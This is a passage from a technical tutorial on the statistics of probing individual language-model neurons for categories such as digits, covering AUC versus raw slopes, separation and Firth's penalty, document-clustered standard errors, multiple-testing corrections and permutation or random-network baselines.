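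where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the digit neuron, the AUC is Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92. If someone drew a digit and a non-digit at random many times, the digit would have the higher activation in 92% of the pairs.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived this formula for medical predictors. They concluded that an odds ratio alone cannot show how well a predictor separates two groups, because separation also depends on how much the predictor varies. In their simulations, the formula was least accurate for strongly skewed predictors. In data from 9,298 heart-attack patients, with age as the predictor of death within 30 days, the measured AUC was 0.759. The formula above, which assumes equal variances, gave 0.790, and a version that uses each group's mean and variance gave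 0.760. A researcher who has the activations can avoid this error by computing the AUC directly from the ranks, and use the formula only to see how slope and AUC are related.

The σ in these formulas is the standard deviation within each class. The digit neuron's earlier standardised slope was 2.18 rather than 2 because it was calculated with the standard deviation over all tokens, which also includes the gap between the classes.

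### Why raw slopes cannot rank neurons

Multiplying every activation by c divides the slope by c, because the gap between the means grows by a factor of c and the variance by a factor of c².

In a gated neuron, the scale of $x_{\text{in}}$ is arbitrary. If we multiply the weights that produce $x_{\text{in}}$ by 10 and divide the output weights by 10, the model computes exactly the same function. But the digit neuron's slope would fall from 4 to 0.4, and a ranking by raw slopes would place it far lower. A GELU neuron can't be rescaled this way, because GELU(10x) is not 10 times GELU(x), but its slope still depends on the range of values that training happened to give it.

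Ranges vary widely in practice. The average gap between French and the other languages was about 1.2 for the French neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.3 for those in Qwen3 4B. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps were nearly identical, at 2.12 and 2.11. Under the normal model, the slope for a typical French neuron would be nearly three times as steep in Llama as in Qwen, although the neurons separate French about equally well in both.

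Raw slopes can even reverse the correct order, as these three invented neurons show.

| Neuron | Mean on negatives | Mean on positives | σ | β | βσ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.76 |
| B (the digit neuron) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.98 |

Neuron A has by far the steepest slope, but it separates the classes worst. Its activations vary so little that one unit is ten standard deviations, a larger change than any token produces.

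Several studies of single neurons avoid this problem by using unitless measures. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on proteins, where each token is an amino acid. They computed the AUC for each neuron and category, such as positively charged amino acids, and matched each neuron to the category with the highest AUC. For a later analysis, they kept neurons with an AUC above 0.75. Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations, less than half the digit neuron's gap.

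*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* measures the share of a neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known. For the digit neuron, the variance is 0.2975 over all tokens and 0.25 within each class, so the reduction is 16%. Rescaling the neuron doesn't affect this figure, but the mix of tokens does. If half the tokens were digits, the reduction would be 50%. The AUC would still be 0.92, so it is easier to compare between datasets.

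*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects neurons by the overlap between distributions, which has no units either. For two normal curves two standard deviations apart, like the digit neuron's, the overlap is about 0.32. The researchers repeated the selection with other measures of the distance between distributions. Three measures without units gave almost the same neurons as the overlap did, while two that keep the units of the activation gave noticeably different ones, as one would expect if neurons differed enough in scale to distort a ranking.

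### When the log-odds are not a straight line

With unequal variances, the a² terms no longer cancel. If positives have standard deviation σ₁ and negatives have σ₀, the log-odds are

$$\text{constant} + \left(\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1^2}-\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}\right)a + \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right)a^2.$$

Suppose the digit neuron's activations on digits had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5. The log-odds would then be −4.28 + 0.4a + 1.5a², which is lowest near a = −0.13 and rises on both sides. A token with an activation of −2 would have a 72% probability of being a digit, because non-digits almost never have activations that low. The probe can fit only a straight line to the log-odds, so with a positive slope it would rank that token below nearly all others. This error has little effect here, since very few digits have such low activations.

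The coefficient is a much worse test of selectivity when the neuron's mean activation is the same on the category as on other tokens. For example, a gated neuron might have a mean of 0.2 on all tokens, but a standard deviation of 1.5 on digits and 0.5 on everything else. It would respond strongly to many digits, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. Among 10,000 tokens with 500 digits, about 91 digits and on average fewer than one non-digit would lie more than 2 units from the mean, so a rule that flags those tokens would have a precision of about 99% and a recall of 18%. Yet the slope would approach zero as the number of tokens grew, and the AUC would be 0.5.

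In a simpler example, the slope is zero even though the activation determines the category exactly. The neuron's activation is exactly 1 on every positive, 0 on half the negatives and 2 on the other half. With 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, the total activation is 500 × 1 + 4,750 × 0 + 4,750 × 2 = 10,000.

At β = 0, the probe gives every token a probability of 5%. The expected total activation on positives is therefore 5% of 10,000, or 500, which equals the actual total. Both score equations hold, and because the log-likelihood has a single peak, β = 0 is the best fit, so the fit shows no relationship. The AUC is 0.5, since a positive ranks above half the negatives and below the other half. More data of the same kind wouldn't change either result.

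The balance in this example is easily upset. If 60% of the negatives had an activation of 0 and 40% had an activation of 2, the slope would be positive. If the percentages were reversed, it would be negative. The neuron responds to the category in the same way in both cases, so the sign comes from the mix of negatives.

A category in the middle of a neuron's range can matter to later layers, even though the neuron only adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. Later layers are nonlinear and can pick out a middle range. For example, two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the activation's distance from 1. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also makes such a category more plausible, since a neuron whose concepts have separate mean activations will have some concepts between others.

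The researcher can catch most of these failures by sorting the tokens into bins by activation and plotting the log-odds of the category in each bin. A roughly straight line supports using a single slope, while a U shape or a hump rules it out. For a gated neuron, the researcher can also give the probe two inputs, max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0), so that positive and negative responses each get their own slope. This would reveal the neuron that responds to digits in both directions. For a category in the middle of the range, adding a² as a second input works better, although in the perfect example above the coefficients would then grow without limit because of separation.

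### The null hypothesis and its tests

The p-value in a regression table is for the null hypothesis that β = 0. If the model is right, this hypothesis means that the odds of the category are the same at every activation. Even if the model is wrong, testing the slope is much like testing for a difference in mean activation between positives and negatives. At β = 0, every token's predicted probability is the overall share of positives, and the second score equation then holds only if the two means are equal. In a large enough sample, the fitted slope is therefore close to zero exactly when the means are nearly equal.

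The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. There are three standard ways to compute the statistic.

The Wald test divides the fitted slope by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat\beta}{\text{SE}(\hat\beta)}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\beta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-\bar a_w)^2}}.$$

Here $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, as in the Newton update, and $\bar a_w$ is the average activation weighted by $w_i$. Under the null hypothesis, z is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05. statsmodels uses this test to compute the p-value it prints next to each coefficient.

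The likelihood-ratio test compares two fitted models, one with the slope and one with only an intercept:

$$\text{LR} = 2\left[\ell(\hat\alpha,\hat\beta) - \ell(\hat\alpha_0, 0)\right].$$

The score test needs only the model without the slope. It measures how steeply the log-likelihood rises at β = 0, relative to how much that steepness would vary by chance:

$$S = \frac{\left[\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\,a_i\right]^2}{\bar y(1-\bar y)\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

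Software compares LR and S with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 3.84. The square of the Wald z has the same reference distribution.

For the digit neuron with 10,000 tokens, a typical sample gives a standard error of 0.136 and z ≈ 29.5, so the Wald statistic, z², is about 870. The log-likelihood is about −1,985 without the slope and −1,180 with it, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 1,610. The score statistic is 475²/141, or about 1,600. The Wald statistic is lower because it uses the weights at the fitted slope, where the predicted probabilities for most tokens are close to 0 or 1. Those tokens get little weight, which makes the standard error larger. The difference doesn't matter in practice here, since even the Wald p-value is around 10⁻¹⁹⁰. When the slope is close to zero, all three statistics are nearly equal.

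The score statistic also equals N × r², where N is the number of tokens and r is the correlation between the activation and the 0/1 label. This r² is the reduction in variance that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses. It is 16% for the digit neuron, and 16% of 10,000 is the 1,600 above. Because the statistic is the strength of the association multiplied by the amount of data, the p-value alone cannot separate the two.

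### A million tokens

A sample of a million tokens is easy to collect. Suppose 5% of them are positive and the means of the two classes are only 0.02 standard deviations apart. Then r² is about 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.000019. Multiplying r² by the sample size gives z² ≈ 19, so z ≈ 4.4 and p ≈ 10⁻⁵, which most researchers would call highly significant.

However, the neuron is almost useless as a detector. Its AUC is Φ(0.02/√2) ≈ 0.506, so if we drew 1,000 random pairs of one token in the category and one outside it, the token in the category would have the higher activation in about 506 pairs. An activation one standard deviation higher raises the probability of the category from 5% to 5.1%.

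The next table gives typical results for the same neuron in samples of different sizes.

| Tokens | z | p-value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.506 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.506 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.506 |
| 10,000,000 | 13.8 | below 10⁻⁴² | 0.506 |

The digit neuron (AUC 0.92) would reach a score statistic of 19 with only about 120 tokens, six of them digits, although the chi-squared approximation is rough with so few positives. Two neurons can therefore have about the same p-value even when one separates the classes well and the other barely does.

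The coefficient is also unlikely to be exactly zero for most neurons. A neuron that responds slightly to a token's position in the sentence, or to the topic of the document, will have a slightly different mean activation on any category whose positions or topics differ from those of other tokens. With enough tokens, the test will detect that difference. This is a problem for methods that use significance as a filter, such as the chi-squared test in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. In a larger sample, more neurons would pass the same p-value threshold, so the number that pass depends partly on how much text the researchers used.

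The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the neuron is unrelated to the category, so a small p-value is not the probability that this assumption is true. It also doesn't measure how strong the relationship is or show whether the neuron responds to other things. The calculation treats tokens as independent observations from a single planned test, which they rarely are when neurons are studied on running text.

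A large p-value is weak evidence too, because it may come from a small sample or from a category whose activations fall in the middle of the neuron's range. A researcher who has plotted the log-odds and suspects a curve can add a² to the probe and use a likelihood-ratio test to compare it with an intercept-only model. The test has two degrees of freedom, so its 5% threshold is 5.99.

### An interval beside the p-value

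A researcher should report an interval for a standardised effect next to the p-value. The simplest choice is the standardised slope βσ, where σ is the within-class standard deviation. Its approximate 95% interval runs from $(\hat\beta - 1.96\,\text{SE})\,\sigma$ to $(\hat\beta + 1.96\,\text{SE})\,\sigma$, if one ignores the uncertainty in σ. The formula from the normal model then converts both ends to AUCs.

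For the digit neuron with 10,000 tokens, the interval for βσ is 1.87 to 2.13, which corresponds to an AUC between 0.91 and 0.93. For the weak neuron with a million tokens, the interval is 0.011 to 0.029, which corresponds to an AUC between 0.503 and 0.508. Both p-values are tiny, but the intervals clearly distinguish the two neurons.

A researcher can also use the interval to rule a neuron out. Suppose they decide in advance to study a neuron only if its classes are at least one standard deviation apart, which means an AUC of about 0.76. The weak neuron's interval lies far below that, so they can drop it with confidence despite its p-value of 10⁻⁵. Suppose another neuron has a standardised slope of 0.3 in a sample of 200 tokens with ten positives. Its p-value is about 0.36, and its interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.94. This neuron could be useless or nearly good enough to study, and the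 researcher needs more tokens to find out.

If the activations are clearly not normal, it is better to compute the AUC from the ranks and get its confidence interval by resampling whole documents. Neither the AUC nor the standardised slope will show that a category's tokens fall in the middle of the neuron's activation range, so the report should also include the plot of log-odds against activation.

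## When is the p-value wrong?

The usual p-value and confidence interval are valid only if the fitted slope is finite, the tokens are independent observations, and the researcher planned a single test before looking at the data. Single-neuron probes can violate all three conditions. An infinite slope makes the p-value too large, so an excellent detector can look useless. Dependent tokens and unplanned tests usually make the p-value too small.

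### Detectors with no false alarms

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an activation of 1 on 450 of the 500 digits in the running dataset, and 0 on the other 50 digits and all 9,500 non-digits. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 90%, compared with 71% and 32% for the digit neuron at the probe's cut-off.

Among the tokens on which this neuron does not fire, 50 are digits and 9,500 are not, so the intercept converges to log(50/9,500) ≈ −5.25. The neuron fires on 450 tokens, all of them digits. A steeper slope raises the predicted probability for those tokens and does not affect the others, so the likelihood increases with the slope and has no maximum.

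Finite estimates exist if and only if no linear combination of the inputs separates the two classes, a general rule that Albert and Anderson found in 1984 and *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* (Geroldinger, Blagus and colleagues, 2022) restates. With one neuron, the estimates are finite only if no cut-off on its activation separates the classes. Here a cut-off at zero separates them, so the slope is infinite, even though 50 digits lie exactly on the cut-off with all the non-digits. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation. The SAS manual page *The LOGISTIC Procedure* gives as an example any two-by-two table with one empty cell, and this neuron's table has one.

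Software can't reach an infinite slope, so it stops and reports its current estimates. In this example, each later Newton step adds about 1 to the slope, while the standard error grows much faster.

| Newton steps | Slope | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 21.4 | 156 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 26.4 | 1,895 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

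The standard error grows because the predicted probabilities for the 450 firing tokens approach 0 or 1, so these tokens add almost nothing to the curvature of the log-likelihood. The p-value then depends mainly on when the fitting program stops iterating.

The Wald test becomes unreliable even before separation is perfect. The next table shows the results when the same neuron also fires on a few non-digits.

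| Firings on non-digits | Precision | Slope | Wald z | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 6.7 | 37.5 | 2,825 |
| 10 | 98% | 9.1 | 25.9 | 3,249 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 11.4 | 11.2 | 3,331 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite | near 0 | 3,345 |

The neuron's Wald z falls from row to row even though the neuron becomes a better detector. *Wald's Test as Applied to Hypotheses in Logit Analysis* (Hauck and Donner, 1977) showed that the Wald statistic can shrink to zero as the estimate moves away from the null, which is now called the Hauck–Donner effect. A researcher who ranked neurons by z would put the one with no false alarms last.

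Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, reanalysed Hauck and Donner's data. If the data described a neuron, 25 of the 100 tokens on which it is silent would belong to the category, as would R of the 100 tokens on which it fires. As R rises, the Wald statistic increases until R is about 91 and then decreases. The usual formula for the standard error gives z = 8.1 at R = 91 but only 5.5 at R = 99, while the likelihood-ratio statistic rises from 99 to 142. Yee proves that the likelihood-ratio statistic cannot show this effect in such a table, and that the Wald statistic can show it only if the log odds ratio is at least 2. For a neuron whose activation is either 0 or 1, the log odds ratio is the slope, so the effect can occur only for strong detectors.

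The simplest remedy is the likelihood-ratio test. Its two log-likelihoods stay finite even when the slope estimate is infinite. For the neuron with no false alarms, they are −312 and −1,985, which gives the test statistic of 3,345 in the table.

A researcher who also wants a finite slope can use Firth's penalty. The quantity to maximise is

$$\ell(\alpha,\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det I(\alpha,\beta)$$

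where I is the curvature matrix from the Newton update. As the slope grows, the weights of the firing tokens shrink, so the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. The maximum is therefore always at a finite slope. Geroldinger and colleagues note that Firth's estimates don't depend on the units of the inputs, which is an advantage over the L2 penalty. For an on/off neuron, the penalty amounts to adding half a token to each cell of the two-by-two table. The slope is then log(450.5 × 9,500.5 / (0.5 × 50.5)) ≈ 12.0.

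The standard error of this slope is about 1.4, so the Wald z is 8.5, which is highly significant but far too low for such a good detector. Heinze and Schemper, who recommended Firth's method for separation in 2002, found that penalised likelihood-ratio tests are often preferable to Wald tests. Here the penalised likelihood-ratio statistic is about 3,340.

Firth's method is less reliable for estimating the size of a slope than for testing its significance. SAS simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations with a true slope of 16, which is an odds ratio of about 9 million. Firth's method gave an average odds ratio of only 232, although the lower confidence limit was above 10 in every dataset.

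An extremely large standard error is a reliable sign of separation in practice, according to *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*. Collecting more data until the classes overlap can also remove separation, but *Bring More Data!* found this less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original data. It would also never work for a neuron that fires only on the token category.

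In a GELU or gated neuron, the activations on the 50 missed digits would be small but not identical, and would probably overlap with those on the non-digits, which would make the slope finite. Separation is more likely with ReLU neurons, with activations converted to on or off, and with categories that have few positives.

### Tokens from the same document

A tax guide contains many digits, and a neuron that responds to financial text will be active throughout it. The ordinary test treats each of the guide's tokens as separate evidence that the neuron responds to digits, although the digits and the activity occur together because of the topic all the tokens share.

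It is possible to work out how much this matters. Suppose every document has m tokens. Let ρₐ be the correlation between the activations of two tokens from the same document, and ρ_y the correlation between their labels. The score test uses the sum of $(y_i-\bar y)(a_i-\bar a)$ over all tokens. If the neuron is unrelated to the category, each token adds $\sigma_a^2\sigma_y^2$ to the variance of this sum. Each token also has m − 1 partners in its document, and each partner adds $\rho_a\sigma_a^2\cdot\rho_y\sigma_y^2$. For N tokens, the variance is

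$$N\sigma_a^2\sigma_y^2\,\left[1+(m-1)\rho_a\rho_y\right].$$

The ordinary test leaves out the bracketed factor. *Spatially Correlated Data* (Cameron and Miller, 2025) gives a similar factor for the slope in linear regression.

With m = 500, ρₐ = 0.2 and ρ_y = 0.1, the bracket is 1 + 499 × 0.02 ≈ 11, so the standard error should be √11 ≈ 3.3 times as large. The weak neuron's z in a million tokens then falls from 4.4 to 1.3, and its p-value rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.19. The digit neuron's z falls from 29.5 to about 8.9, which is still very strong evidence.

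The variance grows only if both correlations are above zero. If digits were scattered at random across documents, ρ_y would be zero and the ordinary test would be valid even for a neuron that follows the topic. If the category is French text, every token in a French document has the same label, so ρ_y = 1. With the same m and ρₐ, the bracket is then about 101, and the correct z is about a tenth of the value the software prints.

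Documents of unequal length make the problem worse, because m should then be the average document length, weighting each document by its length. If half the documents had 100 tokens and half had 900, this average would be 820 rather than 500, and the bracket would be about 17.

A document-clustered standard error corrects for this without separate estimates of ρₐ and ρ_y. After fitting the probe, the researcher computes one sum for each document g:

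$$u_g = \sum_{i\in g}(y_i-p_i)(a_i-\bar a_w), \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{cluster}}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_g u_g^2}}{\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a_w)^2}.$$

When the terms within a document tend to have the same sign, their sum is larger than if they were independent and partly cancelled, so the standard error grows. The slope doesn't change. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, Cameron and Miller (2015) recommend cluster-robust standard errors when there are many clusters, and warn that the default ones can greatly overstate precision.

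The alternative is the document bootstrap mentioned earlier, with the standard deviation of the slopes over perhaps 1,000 resamples as the standard error.

Both methods need enough documents. The 10,000 tokens of the running example might come from only 20 documents of 500 tokens each, and the clustered formula tends to underestimate the variance when there are few documents. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, got more reliable results with few or unequal clusters. They used the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, and new kinds of bootstrap. But their methods are for linear regression, and MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, concludes that no method is reliable in every case.

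Sampling more documents is therefore better than taking more tokens from each. A million tokens could come from 20,000 documents, with 50 chosen at random from each. With the same correlations, the bracket would be about 2 instead of 11, and the weak neuron's z would be 3.1.

Separation and clustering can occur together. Geroldinger and colleagues tested ways to combine Firth's penalty with methods for clustered data. If the fit treats observations as independent, their methods all give the ordinary Firth slope, so a researcher can compute that slope first and then a clustered standard error for it. Geroldinger and colleagues also apply a small-sample correction, because the clustered standard error would otherwise be too small.

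### Ten digits in 500 tokens

The 500 digit tokens are repetitions of ten token types, "0" to "9". Suppose 150 of them are "1", and a neuron responds to "1" but to no other digit. Its mean activation is 1.2 on "1" and 0.2 on everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean over all digit tokens is then 0.5, and the score test gives z ≈ 12.7. The software would report a highly significant association with digits, although nine of the ten digits have no effect on the neuron.

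If the researcher averages over each type first, there are ten observations, nine at 0.2 and one at 1.2. Their mean is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.1. Compared with 0.2 on non-digits, this gives t = 1.0 with nine degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.34. (The calculation ignores the small sampling error in each average.)

Psychologists had the same problem with experiments on words. Herbert Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised studies that tested whether results would hold for new participants but not for new words. People might read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs only because of a few unusual words in the lists. He argued that researchers should treat the words as a random sample from the language, as they already did with participants.

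Clark's argument concerns generalising from a sample of words, so one could reasonably object that it doesn't apply to digits, since there are only ten single digits and all of them are in the data. A researcher who claims only that the neuron's average activation is higher on digit tokens doesn't need to generalise to other digits. But "this neuron detects digits" suggests that it responds to each of them, and the neuron's average activation on each of the ten digits shows this better than any p-value. For larger categories, such as past-tense verbs, the corpus contains only some of the types, so Clark's argument applies fully.

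If the running example's digit neuron had averages for the ten digits with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the test on types would give t ≈ 10.5 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is much weaker evidence than the token-level result, but still convincing. The researcher could also leave out each digit in turn, fit the probe without it, and check whether the probe recognises it.

Token types also repeat among the negatives. Commas and words such as "the" make up a large share of ordinary text, so an unusual activation on one of them can shift the negatives' mean. Clustering by document doesn't solve this, because the same types occur across documents. The researcher can resample both documents and types, or at least check that the result holds when every type has equal weight.

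### Thousands of neurons

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. If a researcher tested them all and none had any relation to digits, about 5% (1,843 neurons) would still have p < 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known demonstration of the problem from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some places in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

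The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small, the corrected threshold is 0.05/36,864 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, or a z of about 4.8. If no neuron is related to the category, the chance that at least one passes is at most 5%. The digit neuron would easily pass on ordinary standard errors, while the weak neuron with z = 4.4 would fail.

Bonferroni is strict when a researcher expects to find many neurons and can accept a few mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the neurons that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values of all M tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

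$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q.$$

The k neurons with the smallest p-values then pass. If q = 0.05, on average no more than 5% of the discoveries are false, provided the tests are independent or have a certain form of positive dependence.

For example, suppose five neurons have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the first passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the largest one below its threshold, so the first three neurons pass.

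M must include every test the researcher ran. Someone who tries ten categories on all the neurons of GPT-2 small has run 368,640 tests, even if the paper discusses only one category.

Neither correction works if the p-values are already wrong, so the researcher has to fix the standard errors first. If no neuron in GPT-2 small were related to digits, but the tokens had the within-document correlations described earlier, the z values would have a standard deviation of 3.3 instead of 1. About 20,000 neurons would have p < 0.05, and more than 5,000 would pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

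### Choosing first and testing afterwards

A researcher who picks the neuron with the largest z and then tests only that neuron has still run 36,864 tests. Among that many unrelated neurons, the largest |z| would typically be about 4.3, which gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A Bonferroni correction for all 36,864 tests would account for this.

The correction doesn't fix the inflated effect size. In a sample of 10,000 tokens with 500 positives, the best unrelated neuron would appear to have a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations and an AUC of about 0.55. With 200 tokens and ten positives, its AUC would be roughly 0.84, although the normal approximation is poor with so few positives. On new documents, its expected AUC would be 0.5 in both cases. Testing the neuron on held-out documents therefore gives a fair estimate of the AUC and needs no correction for the search. If the researcher tests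 20 neurons this way, the p-values need correcting only for those 20 tests.

A p-value is harder to correct when the category was chosen after seeing the data. Researchers often look at the passages on which a neuron is most active and name a category that fits them. If most of those passages contain digits, a test for digits on the same text is likely to succeed. Researchers may also widen the category to include month names after noticing that the neuron fires on "March". A Bonferroni correction requires the number of categories they might have chosen, and that number is not definite. The only safe approach is to write down the rule for the category and then test it on new text.

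*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* shows how these problems can combine. In each layer of Llama 3, the researchers took the 100 neurons that were most often important for predicting each of four word classes. Many neurons were on more than one list, so there were about 6,620 distinct neurons across all layers. The researchers then ran chi-squared tests on counts from the same sentences and kept the 5,228 neurons with p < 0.05. The paper describes no correction for the number of tests.

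If none of the neurons were related to word class and the first step had no effect on the test, only about 330 would have passed, so multiple testing alone can't explain the result. But the first step tends to select neurons whose count for one class is high partly by luck, which makes their chi-squared p-values too small. Some of the 5,228 are probably false discoveries, and we can't tell how many from the p-values.

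The researchers kept half of their sentences for a second stage. Classifiers trained and tested on that half used the chosen neurons to predict the class of the next word, with an average accuracy of 84% across layers. This test gives good evidence that the neurons as a group carry information about word class, but it doesn't check each neuron individually. Accuracy was about the same with the neurons that the chi-squared test had removed, so that filter seems to have made little difference to prediction.

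### Is zero the right comparison?

With these corrections, the p-value is a fair test of β = 0. But few neurons have a slope of exactly zero, so it is often more useful to test whether the association is stronger than it would be for an irrelevant category or an untrained network. A researcher can do this by simulating either case many times.

For a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe, and records a statistic T such as the AUC or the absolute value of z. After B shuffles, the p-value is

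$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. It prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of shuffles B. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Shuffling labels freely across all tokens gives nearly the same answer as the ordinary test, including the same overconfidence when tokens are clustered. To avoid this, the shuffle has to preserve the clustering. For French text, this means shuffling labels between whole documents. For digits, researchers can shift each document's sequence of labels by a random number of positions, wrapping labels from the end around to the beginning. Each document then keeps its number of digits, and phone numbers stay in one piece, but the labels no longer line up with the activations.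 Because each document's averages stay the same, this tests whether the neuron's activation follows digits within documents, not whether it is higher in documents with many digits.

Permutation can also correct for testing many neurons. For each shuffle, the researcher computes T for every neuron and keeps the largest value. A neuron passes if its real T is above 95% of these maxima. This is usually less strict than Bonferroni when neurons are correlated, since 100 neurons that behave alike don't count as 100 separate chances of a false positive.

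Shuffled labels are still a weak comparison because they break the link between labels and token types. Most neurons respond to token identity to some extent, so even an arbitrary set of types will have an unusual mean activation. To preserve the link, the researcher can draw ten types at random, with about the same frequencies as the ten digits, label all their occurrences as positives, and fit the probe. Repeating this many times shows how well the neuron separates arbitrary categories from other tokens. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks also use random word labels, but to test the probe rather than the neuron.

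Suppose a neuron's average activation varies between types with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its activation varies within each type with a standard deviation of 0.5. For random sets of ten types with 50 tokens each, the gap between positives and negatives has a standard deviation of about 0.067, but the ordinary formula gives only about 0.025. About 47% of these meaningless categories would therefore have p < 0.05. The digit neuron's gap of 1.0 would still be about 15 of the larger standard deviations from zero, so comparing it with random sets wouldn't change the conclusion for a strong detector.

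### Random networks

A researcher can also change the network instead of the labels. A randomly initialised network has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, so training cannot have given its neurons any function.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran a random BERT on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. In every layer, the researchers computed the principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, and correlated each one with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations had p < 0.05. A probe on a layer's activations also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with some success. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they did not expect the correlations to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

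The harder cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network. For these, the paper's appendix proposes a test that uses the same p-value formula as the permutation test. Here T is a score such as the probe's accuracy, and each $T_b$ is the same score after repeating the whole analysis on a different random network. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

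The researchers first applied the test to sentiment probes on 1,000 IMDb sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.

In a third experiment, they tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m on their names. For the random baseline, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the activations after the last random layer still explained about 38%. In its final layers, the trained model predicted location about 25 standard deviations better than the random baseline, so it had learned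 something about location that was not in the embeddings.

All of these experiments used whole layers or combinations of neurons. A test of one neuron needs some adjustment, because neuron 1,234 in a random network doesn't correspond to neuron 1,234 in the trained one. If the researcher chose the trained neuron as the best of 36,864, they should compare it with the best neuron in each random network. This also corrects for multiple testing. Applying Bonferroni to separate tests of every neuron at the 0.05 level would require more than 700,000 random networks, since the smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1).

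The main objection to this null is that a random network still preserves information about token identity. Different tokens enter it as different vectors, and random layers don't erase the differences. A probe on a whole layer can therefore learn which tokens belong to the category. Even single neurons may look selective by chance. If a random neuron's values for the ten digits were independent, all ten would be above its median with probability 1 in 1,024, which would be about 36 of 36,864 neurons. With trained embeddings, this would probably happen more often, because digits tend to have similar vectors.

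*Dead Salmons* accepts this point and says that its result for parts of speech doesn't mean the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings. The test measures how much the trained model adds.

A neuron that does no better than the random networks could still be a good digit detector; the result would only mean that such a detector can arise without training. Random networks are a better comparison for testing whether a model has learned a category, particularly one that depends on context, such as "read" as a past-tense verb. Random token sets are more suitable for testing whether a neuron responds to digits rather than to an arbitrary group of tokens.

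## Which tokens should serve as negatives?

The slope depends on the neuron's mean activation on both the positives and the negatives, so choosing different negatives can change the same neuron's slope or even reverse its sign.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a probe for the names of politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, very few are people's names, so a neuron that responds to any person's name will score about as well as one that responds only to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to politicians from one that responds to all political content, including phrases such as "The Democratic Party".

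The researchers had a similar problem with athletes. Their dataset contained the surnames of players of five sports, and some neurons were active on the players of just one. When they computed these neurons' average activation on each token in the vocabulary, most responded to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

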